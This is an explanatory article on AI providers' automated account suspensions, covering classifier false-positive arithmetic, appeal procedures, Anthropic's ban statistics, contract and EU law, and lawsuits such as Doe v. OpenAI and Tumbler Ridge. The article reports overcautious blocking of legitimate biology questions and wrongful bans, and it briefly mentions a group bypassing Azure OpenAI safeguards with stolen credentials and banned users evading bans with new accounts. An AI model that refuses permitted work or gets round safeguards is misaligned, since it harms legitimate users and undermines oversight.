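Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because violators are rare. If a hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which are breaking a serious rule, a classifier that catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 950 violators and 4,995 other accounts. About 84% of its flags will be wrong.

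- Violators flagged: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- Innocent accounts flagged: 0.5% of 999,000 = 4,995
- Share of flagged accounts that are violators: 950 ÷ 5,945 = about 16%

So about five out of six flagged accounts are innocent. An employee who has heard that the classifier catches 95% of violators might easily assume a flag is 95% likely to be right. A provider that knew these numbers could hardly claim a reasonable belief that a user had broken the rules based on a flag alone.

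If a reviewer then clears 90% of the innocent accounts but also 5% of the violators, about 500 innocent accounts and 903 violators remain, so about 64% of the remaining accounts are violators. This is far better, but more than a third of the suspensions would still be wrong. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 990 hours, or a month's work for six people.

The provider could skip the review and raise the threshold instead. If the stricter setting wrongly flagged only 0.05% of innocent accounts but caught 80% of violators, about 62% of the flagged accounts would belong to violators. Innocent customers would fare almost as well as under the review. The provider would also save six people's wages for a month, but it would leave 200 dangerous accounts open, compared with about 97 under the review.

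A flag on one account is more serious when it can get a whole organisation suspended. If a firm has 60 innocent employees and each account has a 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance that none is flagged is 0.995^60, or about 74%. The firm therefore has about a 26% chance of being wrongly locked out. With the reviewer in place, that chance falls to about 3%.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent, but colleagues tend to ask about similar things. An advertising agency's risk is probably well below 26%. If each account at a toxicology laboratory had a 5% chance of a false flag, the laboratory would have a 95% chance of losing access. Organisation-wide suspension therefore affects legitimate specialists most.

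Anthropic suspended the fintech firm Belo, which had more than 60 accounts. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) attributes the mistaken suspension to automated safeguards and says that employees lost access to key workflows and data. It isn't public whether one account or many triggered the suspension.

### Adults suspended as suspected minors

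In April 2026, adults reported that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after its systems flagged them as minors, who aren't allowed to use the consumer product. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts because of "indicators of minor activity", which it doesn't describe. A teacher writing a worksheet or a parent checking homework could plausibly be mistaken for a minor.

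Users can get their accounts back by proving their age through Yoti, an outside company. They can take a selfie and have software estimate their age, photograph an identity document, or use Yoti's own app. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail. Age is easier to prove than good intentions, so this is one of the few accusations that an innocent user can disprove in minutes. But the user loses access first and has to give a third party a photo or other personal data to correct Anthropic's mistake.

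Age classifiers have an advantage because minors are probably much more common than people planning attacks. If 3% of a million users were minors and the classifier had the same error rates as before, about 85% of its flags would be correct. But a person's writing is weak evidence of age. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of adults, only 37% of its flags would be correct, and 48,500 adults would have to prove their age. Anthropic's published enforcement figures don't separate age cases from other bans, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

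From 8 July, a new privacy policy covered both age and identity checks. Biometric Update pointed out that the policy didn't specify the "certain circumstances" in which Anthropic would ask for an identity document. According to the Miami Herald, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that the change applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it let them appeal the flag. If those accounts stay open during the check, this order is better than the one in April.

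### The case for automation, and the reply

Providers couldn't enforce their policies without software. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 650 people working every day. OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearing house in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Software is also fast enough to stop an answer before the user reads it, while a human reviewer might not see the request until the next morning.

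The best argument for accepting false positives is the severity of the harm a missed violation could cause. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5 because it thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and one such person could do more harm than a great many blocked homework questions. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise classifier. Privacy is another argument, since more human review means more strangers reading people's conversations.

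These arguments are much stronger for blocking a request than for suspending an account. If Claude wrongly blocks the pharmacist's question, she loses one answer, though on Fable she usually gets a slightly worse one from another model. If Anthropic wrongly suspends her employer's account, everyone there has to stop using Claude. Blocking also keeps the dangerous answer from reaching anyone, so there is usually time for a person to read the conversation before the provider acts on the account. If an attack is already in progress or a password has been stolen, the provider should suspend the account first and review the case immediately afterwards.

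Human review is also more feasible than 11.4 million bans might suggest. Many of the banned accounts were probably fakes created in bulk, though Anthropic doesn't give a breakdown. Anthropic could leave the fakes to software and still have a person check every case involving a paying organisation, since there must be far fewer of those.

A wide safety margin is also hard to justify for less dangerous uses. It makes sense for questions about nerve agents, where one missed request could be disastrous, but preventing one misleading press release isn't worth suspending five honest firms.

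## Notice, reasons and appeal after a cut-off

Anthropic told Belo by email that automated systems had found a "high volume of signals" that violated the usage policy, and that before the firm lost access, a team had reviewed those signals "to validate our system's findings". The email, which NDTV published, didn't identify a rule, a conversation or an employee.

### Fifteen hours at Belo

Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, announced on X on 17 April 2026 that the firm's 60-plus accounts had been banned. The firm could appeal only through a Google Form. Staff lost their conversation histories and the links they had set up between Claude and other software. Molina wrote that he did not have "the faintest idea" which policy the firm had breached, according to Business Today's *Never put all your eggs in one basket* (2026).

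Access came back after about 15 hours. According to Business Today, Anthropic said the cut-off was a false positive. Molina was more tentative, writing, "Apparently, it was a false positive." He added that "Twitter is a service", presumably meaning that a public complaint had worked better than the form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) noted that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found the mistake itself or was reacting to bad publicity. Many other users claimed they had been submitting the same form for months without result.

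The OECD's incident monitor treats the restored access as confirmation of a malfunction. That is probably right, but a provider might also restore a customer's access just to end an embarrassing story, and Belo never received a public explanation for the ban.

If the email was accurate, Anthropic's staff looked at the evidence and wrongly concluded that there had been a violation. But the sentence about a review may be standard text, in which case Belo learned nothing from it. Whether a review took place matters under the contract, because a real one would help Anthropic show that its mistaken belief was reasonable.

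### What the message leaves out

Six months later, a Claude user in Georgia published an almost identical email. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian passport* (2026) reports that several people lost their accounts after uploading Russian documents to Persona, an identity-checking service. One of them lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude.

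The email to the user in Georgia cited the usage policy. Anthropic hadn't commented, and the cause of the bans is unclear. But if the passports were the cause, the email cited the wrong policy, and a user who appealed by explaining that they had never misused Claude would not be addressing the reason for the ban. Anthropic's rules on location are in its Supported Regions Policy, which doesn't mention citizenship.

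OpenAI doesn't commit to giving reasons either, saying only that it "may notify you with details and reasons" after acting against an account. The user who posted *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* (2026) received a notice that referred to abuse, network abuse and a policy violation, but not to what had happened or when. The user asked for the policy category, the approximate dates and the product involved. They had mainly used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which may read files in a project folder on its own. A classifier might have flagged a file the user never asked about, but the user couldn't tell from the notice.

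Providers have a good reason to keep their detection signals secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it.

Naming the rule reveals much less. A reseller who is told that Anthropic bans reselling learns nothing new. But Belo could have used the name of the rule and a rough date to look for the employee concerned, or to show that there wasn't one.

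Some customers get a warning before they lose access. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension" and says users can appeal it. Appealing a mistaken warning is worthwhile because OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses a sanction. But OpenAI promises warnings only for "certain policy violations", which it doesn't list.

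Anthropic also sends warnings, but its clearest promise to do so before a suspension, in *Reporting, Blocking, and Removing Content from Claude*, covers only users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content" and people who keep filing unfounded reports. A company in Belo's position therefore has a weaker promise of a warning than someone who repeatedly shares illegal material.

### Filing an appeal

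Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells banned users to log in with the closed account and fill out a form. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, a member can click "Request a review", an option that an earlier version of the page didn't mention. One copy of the appeal form asks for a name, email addresses and a message, so users have to guess what they are accused of and fit their defence into a single box.

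OpenAI asks for more on its help page about deactivated accounts, including user and organisation IDs, a description of how the person used the service and, if someone may have stolen the account, the relevant dates. These details can help a customer who was hacked, but not someone who doesn't know what they are accused of.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reasonable efforts to notify business customers | "may notify you" |
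| Reasons | No general promise | May give "details and reasons" |
| Route | Form, after logging in | Link in the email, public form, email or support |
| Reviewer | Safeguards team | "Our team" |
| Duty to reconsider | Team "can further investigate" | "may reassess" |
| Time limit for a reply | None | None |
| Successful appeal | No stated remedy | "we will reverse the enforcement action" |

OpenAI makes the one firm promise in the table, and it applies only after a user's appeal succeeds. OpenAI also warns that misusing the complaints process, for example with "manifestly unfounded" submissions, may lead to further action.

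Less is known about Google's procedure for AI customers. Its general API terms don't require it to give notice of a suspension. *Public Data*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, lists up to two appeals for a disabled Google account and a review time of about two business days for a restriction on Search. Neither figure shows what a developer can expect after losing access to Gemini or Antigravity.

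Anthropic's Safeguards team hears appeals and also designs the company's detection systems. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that a person will read an appeal, or that the second reviewer will be someone other than the first. Neither procedure includes an appeal to anyone outside the company, although the law gives some users further rights.

Anthropic says it will reply "as soon as we can" and warns that responses are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch. The earlier version of its page carried the same warning, so slow replies may be routine.

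### When an appeal goes wrong

On 5 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI suspended some users' accounts. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that it had "incorrectly suspended" them, and it restored them without making each user prove they had done nothing wrong. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) lists the incident at almost 17 hours. Pulsetic's page of the same title (2026) lists it at less than three hours and adds that OpenAI emailed the restored users about their accounts and subscriptions.

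In *Account Deactivated*, a user called rvarella received a ban email and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal, apparently automatically. A support representative on the company's forum confirmed a fault and suggested appealing again, but rvarella replied that the system wouldn't allow it. The representative later wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, that the ban would stand and that OpenAI could give no more information about it.

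The forum thread doesn't show whether the ban was a mistake. OpenAI may have banned rvarella for a real violation on the same day as the fault. But rvarella had no way to tell whether the ban came from a software error or an accusation of misconduct, and pointed out that other people had "thousands of followers to make noise".

The user deactivated on 26 June sent an explanation with attachments and almost immediately got a reply that OpenAI had already reviewed the appeal. On 30 June, another reply rejected an appeal because more than 180 days had passed since the ban, when only four had. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a 180-day limit. This is one person's account, but if the dates are right, nobody could have read the case carefully before sending the 30 June reply.

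OpenAI sometimes corrects its mistakes. A poster in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* quoted an email in which the company admitted it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologised.

### Data and money during a ban

Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their accounts, though it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. This option is valuable because it doesn't depend on winning an appeal. One user in Meduza's article could still export chats after losing all other access and having an appeal rejected. But Anthropic's instructions for organisations on hold mention only how to request a review, so a firm may not be able to retrieve 60 employees' work in the same way.

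OpenAI's representative sent rvarella to the company's Privacy Portal for a copy of the data. The user whose account was deactivated on 26 June had already tried the portal, which offered no way to export data and referred them to the Help Center. Support then sent them a general article on exporting data, but its instructions didn't work for a closed account.

Users can also have billing problems separate from the loss of access. Anthropic had charged the user in New Zealand for a subscription two days before the ban. After the fault on 5 June, OpenAI had to repair subscriptions and credits as well as access. The user who received the apology found that the restored account no longer had its paid subscription. Neither company's appeals page says whether a customer who wins an appeal gets a refund for the days without service.

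### What Anthropic's appeal figures can show

Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The table covers the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
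|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully, or received more appeals that were easy to check, such as those from adults it had mistaken for minors. The later totals may also cover more kinds of ban, because Anthropic mentioned only usage policy violations in the two 2025 reports but from January 2026 also mentioned its terms of service and regional restrictions.

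Only 0.37% of bans in early 2026 were reversed, but the share that were mistakes could be higher, because about 96.5% of bans were never appealed. Some of the users who didn't appeal knew they had broken the rules, and others may have switched to another chatbot and forgotten about it. Many accounts probably belonged to networks like the one with 20,000 fake accounts, whose operators can replace an account more easily than appeal a ban. If nine in ten banned accounts were fake, real users would have received 1.14 million bans, and the 42,000 reversals would be 3.7% of those.

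The 10.6% figure isn't an error rate either. People who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than people who don't, which would make the figure too high for bans in general. But Anthropic reviews its own decisions, and any appeal it wrongly rejects counts as a correct ban. A provider could therefore lower its reversal rate by reading appeals less carefully.

Because of these two problems, estimates of how many accounts Anthropic wrongly banned in six months vary widely. The number is 42,000 if every reversal corrected a real mistake and there were no other mistakes, and about 1.2 million if all its bans were wrong as often as the ones people appealed.

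Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 370 hours, or 46 eight-hour shifts, every day of the week. Complicated cases would take longer, but a company of Anthropic's size could afford to have people review every appeal.

No AI Lockout found no comparable table from OpenAI. The EU's standard reporting form may eventually help. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* says the form already makes platforms' moderation figures easy to compare, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) calls the format "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai.

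A random audit would give a much better estimate of the true error rate. Suppose outside reviewers examined 1,000 bans drawn at random, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found 50 mistakes. The estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. At ten minutes a case, the audit would take one person about 170 hours, or roughly a month.

Most of those 1,000 accounts might be fakes, so Anthropic would need a separate sample of paying organisations to learn how common cases like Belo's are. It should also mix in some flagged accounts that it left open, without telling the reviewers which they were, so that they couldn't assume every case was a violation. Reviewers would still disagree about vague rules. If two reviewers applying the same rule often reached different verdicts on the same accounts, that would be good evidence that customers couldn't follow the rule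 either.

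## What courts and contract law require

A customer who loses an appeal to the provider can still sue, and the court will ask whether the provider followed its contract and whether the law imposes duties beyond it. People who were never customers also sue providers, claiming that the provider should have cut off a dangerous user sooner or warned someone.

### Good faith and its limits

California law reads a duty of good faith into every contract, so neither side may use its powers dishonestly to deprive the other of what it bargained for. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), the state's supreme court held that this duty can't prohibit something the contract expressly permits. The lease in that case allowed the landlord to respond to a tenant's request to sublet by ending the lease and keeping the profit from a higher rent, and the landlord did so. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995),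 an appeals court recognised a narrow exception for contracts that would otherwise promise nothing.

The duty of good faith gives a business almost no protection when Anthropic ends its contract for convenience on 30 days' notice. It helps more against a suspension, because most suspension clauses require the provider to believe or determine something about the customer. A provider that cited a violation it didn't believe in, to get rid of a competitor or an expensive customer, would be acting in bad faith. A sincere but careless mistake is harder to challenge as bad faith, especially under a clause like OpenAI's "if we determine". A customer would probably need the provider's internal emails to prove dishonesty.

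Social media companies have often won these cases on another ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court relied on it to reject a banned user's contract claim. But in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about scam advertisements, a federal appeals court let contract claims proceed because Meta's duty came from its own promise. It isn't clear how either ruling would apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

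English courts look more closely at how a company reached its decision. Renford Braganza, an engineer on a BP tanker, disappeared in the mid-Atlantic in 2009. His contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, he had died through his own wilful act, and BP concluded that he had killed himself. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow by three votes to two. A company with this kind of discretion has to consider the relevant facts, ignore irrelevant ones, and avoid any conclusion that no reasonable company would reach.

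Suppose a provider suspends an English firm because of a single classifier flag, knowing that most such flags are wrong, and never reads the firm's explanation. The firm could use *Braganza* to challenge how the provider made the decision, even if a careful provider might have reached the same one. This would help most where the contract says only "if we determine", since a "reasonably believes" clause already requires reasonable grounds. But *Braganza* was an employment case, and English courts usually don't apply its test to a plain right to terminate, so a provider that expected to lose the argument could end the contract by giving notice.

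### Arbitration

Many customers can't take these arguments to a judge. OpenAI's consumer terms outside Europe require arbitration for most disputes, which means a private arbitrator decides the case, with very little right of appeal. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court let companies use arbitration clauses to stop customers from bringing class actions. That may well end the dispute for someone who has lost a $20 subscription, because few lawyers would take the case for one person.

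Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. But the decisions are usually private and don't bind the next arbitrator, so a customer who wins a dispute over a vague clause does little to help other customers. There appears to be no published ruling from 2025 or 2026 in a case brought by a banned AI user. Possible reasons include arbitration, the small sums involved, and some providers restoring access before anyone sues, as happened with Belo.

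### What European law adds

European law gives some users the right to be told why their access was cut off and to appeal, but the rules cover different services, so a chatbot may fall under one rule and not another.

| Law | Which AI services | What the provider owes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair terms directive, 1993 | Any sold to consumers on standard terms | Fair terms; unfair ones don't bind the consumer | In force |
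| Digital Services Act, Article 14 | Those that transmit or store users' information | Clear rules, applied objectively and proportionately | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Those that store users' information at their request | A statement of reasons | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Those that also spread users' content to the public, except small firms | A free complaints process and access to an outside dispute body | In force |
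| Regulation 2019/1150 | Marketplaces where businesses sell to consumers | Reasons, a complaints process and usually 30 days' notice of termination | Applied from July 2020; the Commission proposed repeal in November 2025 |

The unfair terms directive applies to the most chatbot users. It lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company end the contract at its discretion when the consumer can't, or keep money for services it hasn't supplied when it ends the contract itself. The list also includes terms that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds, and terms that force consumers into arbitration.

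Belo's email would have been inadequate under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. The provider has to give the facts it relied on, identify the contract term, explain why the user's information broke it, and say whether it used automated means. "High volume of signals" doesn't give the user a fact to answer. An AI company could dispute that it is a hosting service, but the user would have a decent argument that it is, because it stores people's conversations and files for them. However, the article applies only when the provider objects to information the user supplied. If Anthropic banned people because of Russian passports, as some of them suspect, it could argue that the article doesn't apply because it objected to where they came from, not to anything they wrote.

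Articles 20 and 21 would help most users more, because they bar platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone and let users then go to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding. Platforms must accept complaints for at least six months, which may be where OpenAI got the 180-day limit it mentioned to the user banned four days earlier. But these articles cover only online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public. That excludes private conversations, though it might include a shared chat or a public gallery. The Commission has classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, but this doesn't extend the two articles to it, since they don't apply to search engines as such.

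Regulation 2019/1150, often called the platform-to-business regulation, protects companies that reach consumers through someone else's marketplace. A firm that sells a service through a store inside ChatGPT could invoke it, and OpenAI would then find it hard to defend its claimed right to remove a GPT for any reason and without notice. Belo couldn't invoke the regulation because it bought Claude as a tool for its own staff. The Commission's repeal proposal includes a transition period for some of the rules, so a developer needs to check which rules still apply.

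### The German Facebook rulings

Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained most clearly what a fair cut-off requires in two rulings of 29 July 2021. Facebook had deleted two users' posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily restricted their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could ban speech that German law allows. It weighed the users' freedom of expression against the company's freedom to run its business and found that neither fully outweighed the other.

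The court held Facebook's deletion and blocking clauses invalid because the terms did not commit the company to the required procedure, and it ordered Facebook to restore the posts. The terms had to promise that Facebook would tell users about a deleted post, at least afterwards. They also had to promise that, before blocking an account, Facebook would tell the user what it planned to do and why, let the user respond, and then decide again. Facebook could skip the advance hearing only in narrow exceptions defined in the terms.

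A provider that wrongly suspected a toxicology firm would first have to write to the firm, naming the rule and describing the conversations that worried it. The firm would explain that it tests antidotes. Someone at the provider would have to read the answer and make a new decision before the provider could suspend the account. A provider that thought an attack was under way could suspend the account immediately, but only if its terms set out that exception.

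OpenAI's European terms nearly meet this requirement. They promise a warning before termination, but it gives users time to export their data rather than a chance to contest the decision. A provider would reply that freedom of expression should count for less with a chatbot because, unlike Facebook, it is not a public forum. That may persuade a court to allow more exceptions. It would be a weaker argument against telling users what they are accused of, because their need to know has little to do with how many people can see the conversation.

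The German rule on unfair standard terms also covers contracts between businesses, so a German firm could use the precedent and ask for its account back if German law governs its contract. Under the American contracts described earlier, a wrongly suspended firm would mostly be arguing over a very small amount of money.

### Doe v. OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a man's ChatGPT account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. He appealed, and on 28 August the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would consider no more appeals. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and apologised. Both emails are attached to *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026), the sworn statement of his former girlfriend.

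The man believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. According to Doe, he used ChatGPT to write psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. On 13 November she asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and preserve his data. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but said it could not discuss what it did about particular users, for privacy reasons. She says he kept his access. In late December and January he sent her threats, one of them encoded, with instructions to have an AI decode it.

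Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts. A criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial, and in April ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him to a mental health facility. OpenAI suspended his account on 8 April and said it was first informed of the situation that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's reply to her in November.

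Doe sued the next day. Her claims included negligence, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which makes someone liable for giving a dangerous thing, such as a car, to a person they should know is unfit to use it. Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from giving the man access to any of its products and to require it to ensure that he hadn't opened new accounts. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

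OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order mainly stopped it from lifting the suspension. Unlike a private ban, the order also created a constitutional problem. OpenAI argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose was too broad, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law keeping registered sex offenders off social media. The law professor Eugene Volokh agreed in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the order raised serious First Amendment concerns. The man wasn't a party to the case, and the court restricted his access without hearing his side.

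One of the man's chats was titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", which sounds like a plan to kill. Volokh guessed from the exhibits that it referred to a theory that mothers with sleep apnea deprive their babies of oxygen. The man himself suspected that the word "aerosolized" had triggered the weapons flag, and one of his files was about breathing and aerosols. So the original ban may have been a false positive for weapons, and the employee who reversed it may have been right on that point. But the man was apparently dangerous in another way. The lawsuit alleges that the account contained the names of people he was targeting, which a reviewer who checks only whether the flag was correct could easily overlook.

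His emails are uncomfortably similar to the complaints of innocent users. He asked for the time stamps and the exact words that had led to the ban, objected that his first appeal had taken only 33 minutes, and said he needed the account for his work. Those are reasonable requests, but a provider can't tell from them who deserves to get an account back.

Doe still has to prove that restoring the account caused her harm, and the man could have harassed her without it. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, called the causation "very attenuated" in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). Her abuse report helps her more than the weapons flag does, because by 13 November she had told OpenAI specifically about the stalking.

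### The ban before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff considered referring her to the police but did not. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that she opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released her name.

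Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, their families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases so that they could be heard in British Columbia, where it said the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

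On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chat logs released on 8 December, except for parts about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge regarded ChatGPT's answers as a central issue, since the user had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, required it to keep the logs secret, but it failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT, which may worry other users.

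American law doesn't usually make anyone responsible for protecting strangers from someone else's violence. California made an exception for therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told a psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and then did so. A therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. Courts haven't settled whether a company has a similar duty when its staff have read threatening chats. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because it had found the account alarming enough to ban.

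### How liability changes the decision to ban

It is too early to tell whether these lawsuits have made providers quicker to ban people, but the risk of damages gives them a financial incentive to do so. Suppose a provider leaves 10,000 flagged accounts open, and one of those users commits an attack that costs the provider $10 million in damages. That comes to $1,000 for each open account. Banning an innocent subscriber who pays $20 a month costs $240 a year in lost fees and probably nothing in damages, so a provider that considered only money would ban all 10,000.

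A business that pays $5,000 a month brings in $60,000 a year, so the same provider would pay someone to investigate its case. Liability therefore disadvantages individuals most, and they already have the weakest contracts.

Careful review could also become a legal risk. When a machine bans someone and nobody reviews the ban, there is no human decision for a plaintiff to challenge. In Doe's case, an employee reversed the ban, and her lawyers can now ask what that employee read. A provider might conclude that it's safer to reject appeals. That would be a mistake if about one appeal in ten succeeds, as in Anthropic's figures for early 2026. A court could reduce this danger by asking whether the review was reasonable given the evidence available, not just whether the user later hurt someone.

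The main complaint from the Tumbler Ridge families is that OpenAI should have called the police. A faster ban would not have answered that complaint, and OpenAI had already banned the shooter more than seven months before the attack, after which she returned to the service. If courts agree with the families, providers will have reason to report more users as well as ban them, and a false positive would then send police to a user's home instead of only cutting off their access.

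### Who needs a court

Providers have rarely gone to court over their usage rules. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) found that no model developer had yet sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts. They thought the developers were probably wise not to sue.

A licence normally works because a copyright owner can permit some uses and forbid others, but copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights or outputs, so the developer may have nothing to license. The developer can still rely on contract law. However, federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims that amount to copyright claims, and the federal appeals courts disagree about which ones. A contract also binds only the people who accepted it. If a user posts ChatGPT's answers online, a rival can collect them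 and train on them without having agreed to the terms.

Other laws don't make up for the limits of contract law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal hacking statute so that a person with lawful access doesn't violate it just by breaking the rules on how to use that access. Henderson and Lemley think persuading a model to answer a forbidden question would rarely violate it either. They think courts are least likely to enforce bans on building competing products, because judges distrust agreements not to compete. Specific rules against dangerous uses have a better chance of being enforced.

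This matters much less to a provider that controls the server, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, it relied on its rule about competing products, the kind Henderson and Lemley consider weakest. Anthropic didn't have to defend that rule before anyone, because OpenAI would have had to sue to get its access back. A company can generally choose its customers even when it can't enforce every condition it sets for them.

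In one well-known case, a federal court ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ, a data analytics firm, from collecting LinkedIn members' public profiles while the case continued. But hiQ was reading pages that anyone could open without an account. LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A banned Claude customer has a much weaker case for a court order restoring access, because they need an account and use Anthropic's computers for every answer.

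A provider can't reliably keep someone off its server if it doesn't know who is using it. The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned under a second account, and one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts. Courts can help in these cases, and the law is firmer, because getting around a login looks much more like hacking than writing a clever prompt does. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen customer credentials to bypass the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service, and a federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group used.

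Developers of open-weight models can't enforce their terms by cutting off access to a server. Stable Diffusion's licences prohibit uses such as harassment, yet when people used open image models to make fake nude pictures of real women, the San Francisco City Attorney sued, rather than a model developer. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to ban, since the public has some say over a statute. They admit that this has a drawback in the United States, where the First Amendment prevents the government from banning much of the hate speech and disinformation that a company can prohibit in its terms.

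## When a statute requires or permits withdrawal

Governments can also withdraw AI systems where a law gives them the power. The European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed powers of this kind. China requires providers to cut off users who break the law, and South Korea lets a ministry order companies to stop a violation. The two main American state laws on advanced AI do not give the government power to withdraw a model.

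### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and a regulator finds that it ranks women below equally qualified men. The regulator might want only to stop new sales, or also to stop employers who already have the software from using it. The AI Act treats these as separate measures, defined in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A *withdrawal* keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A *recall* returns a system that organisations already have to its maker, takes it out of service or disables it.

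A recall is hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model's weights, as it is for Meta when it ends a Llama licence.

The Act also uses "provider" more broadly than AI companies' terms do. The term covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, so the firm selling the hiring software is a provider even if it built the software on Claude. Below, "vendor" means a firm like this. Under the Act, an employer that uses the software is a "deployer".

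### Companies have to act before regulators do

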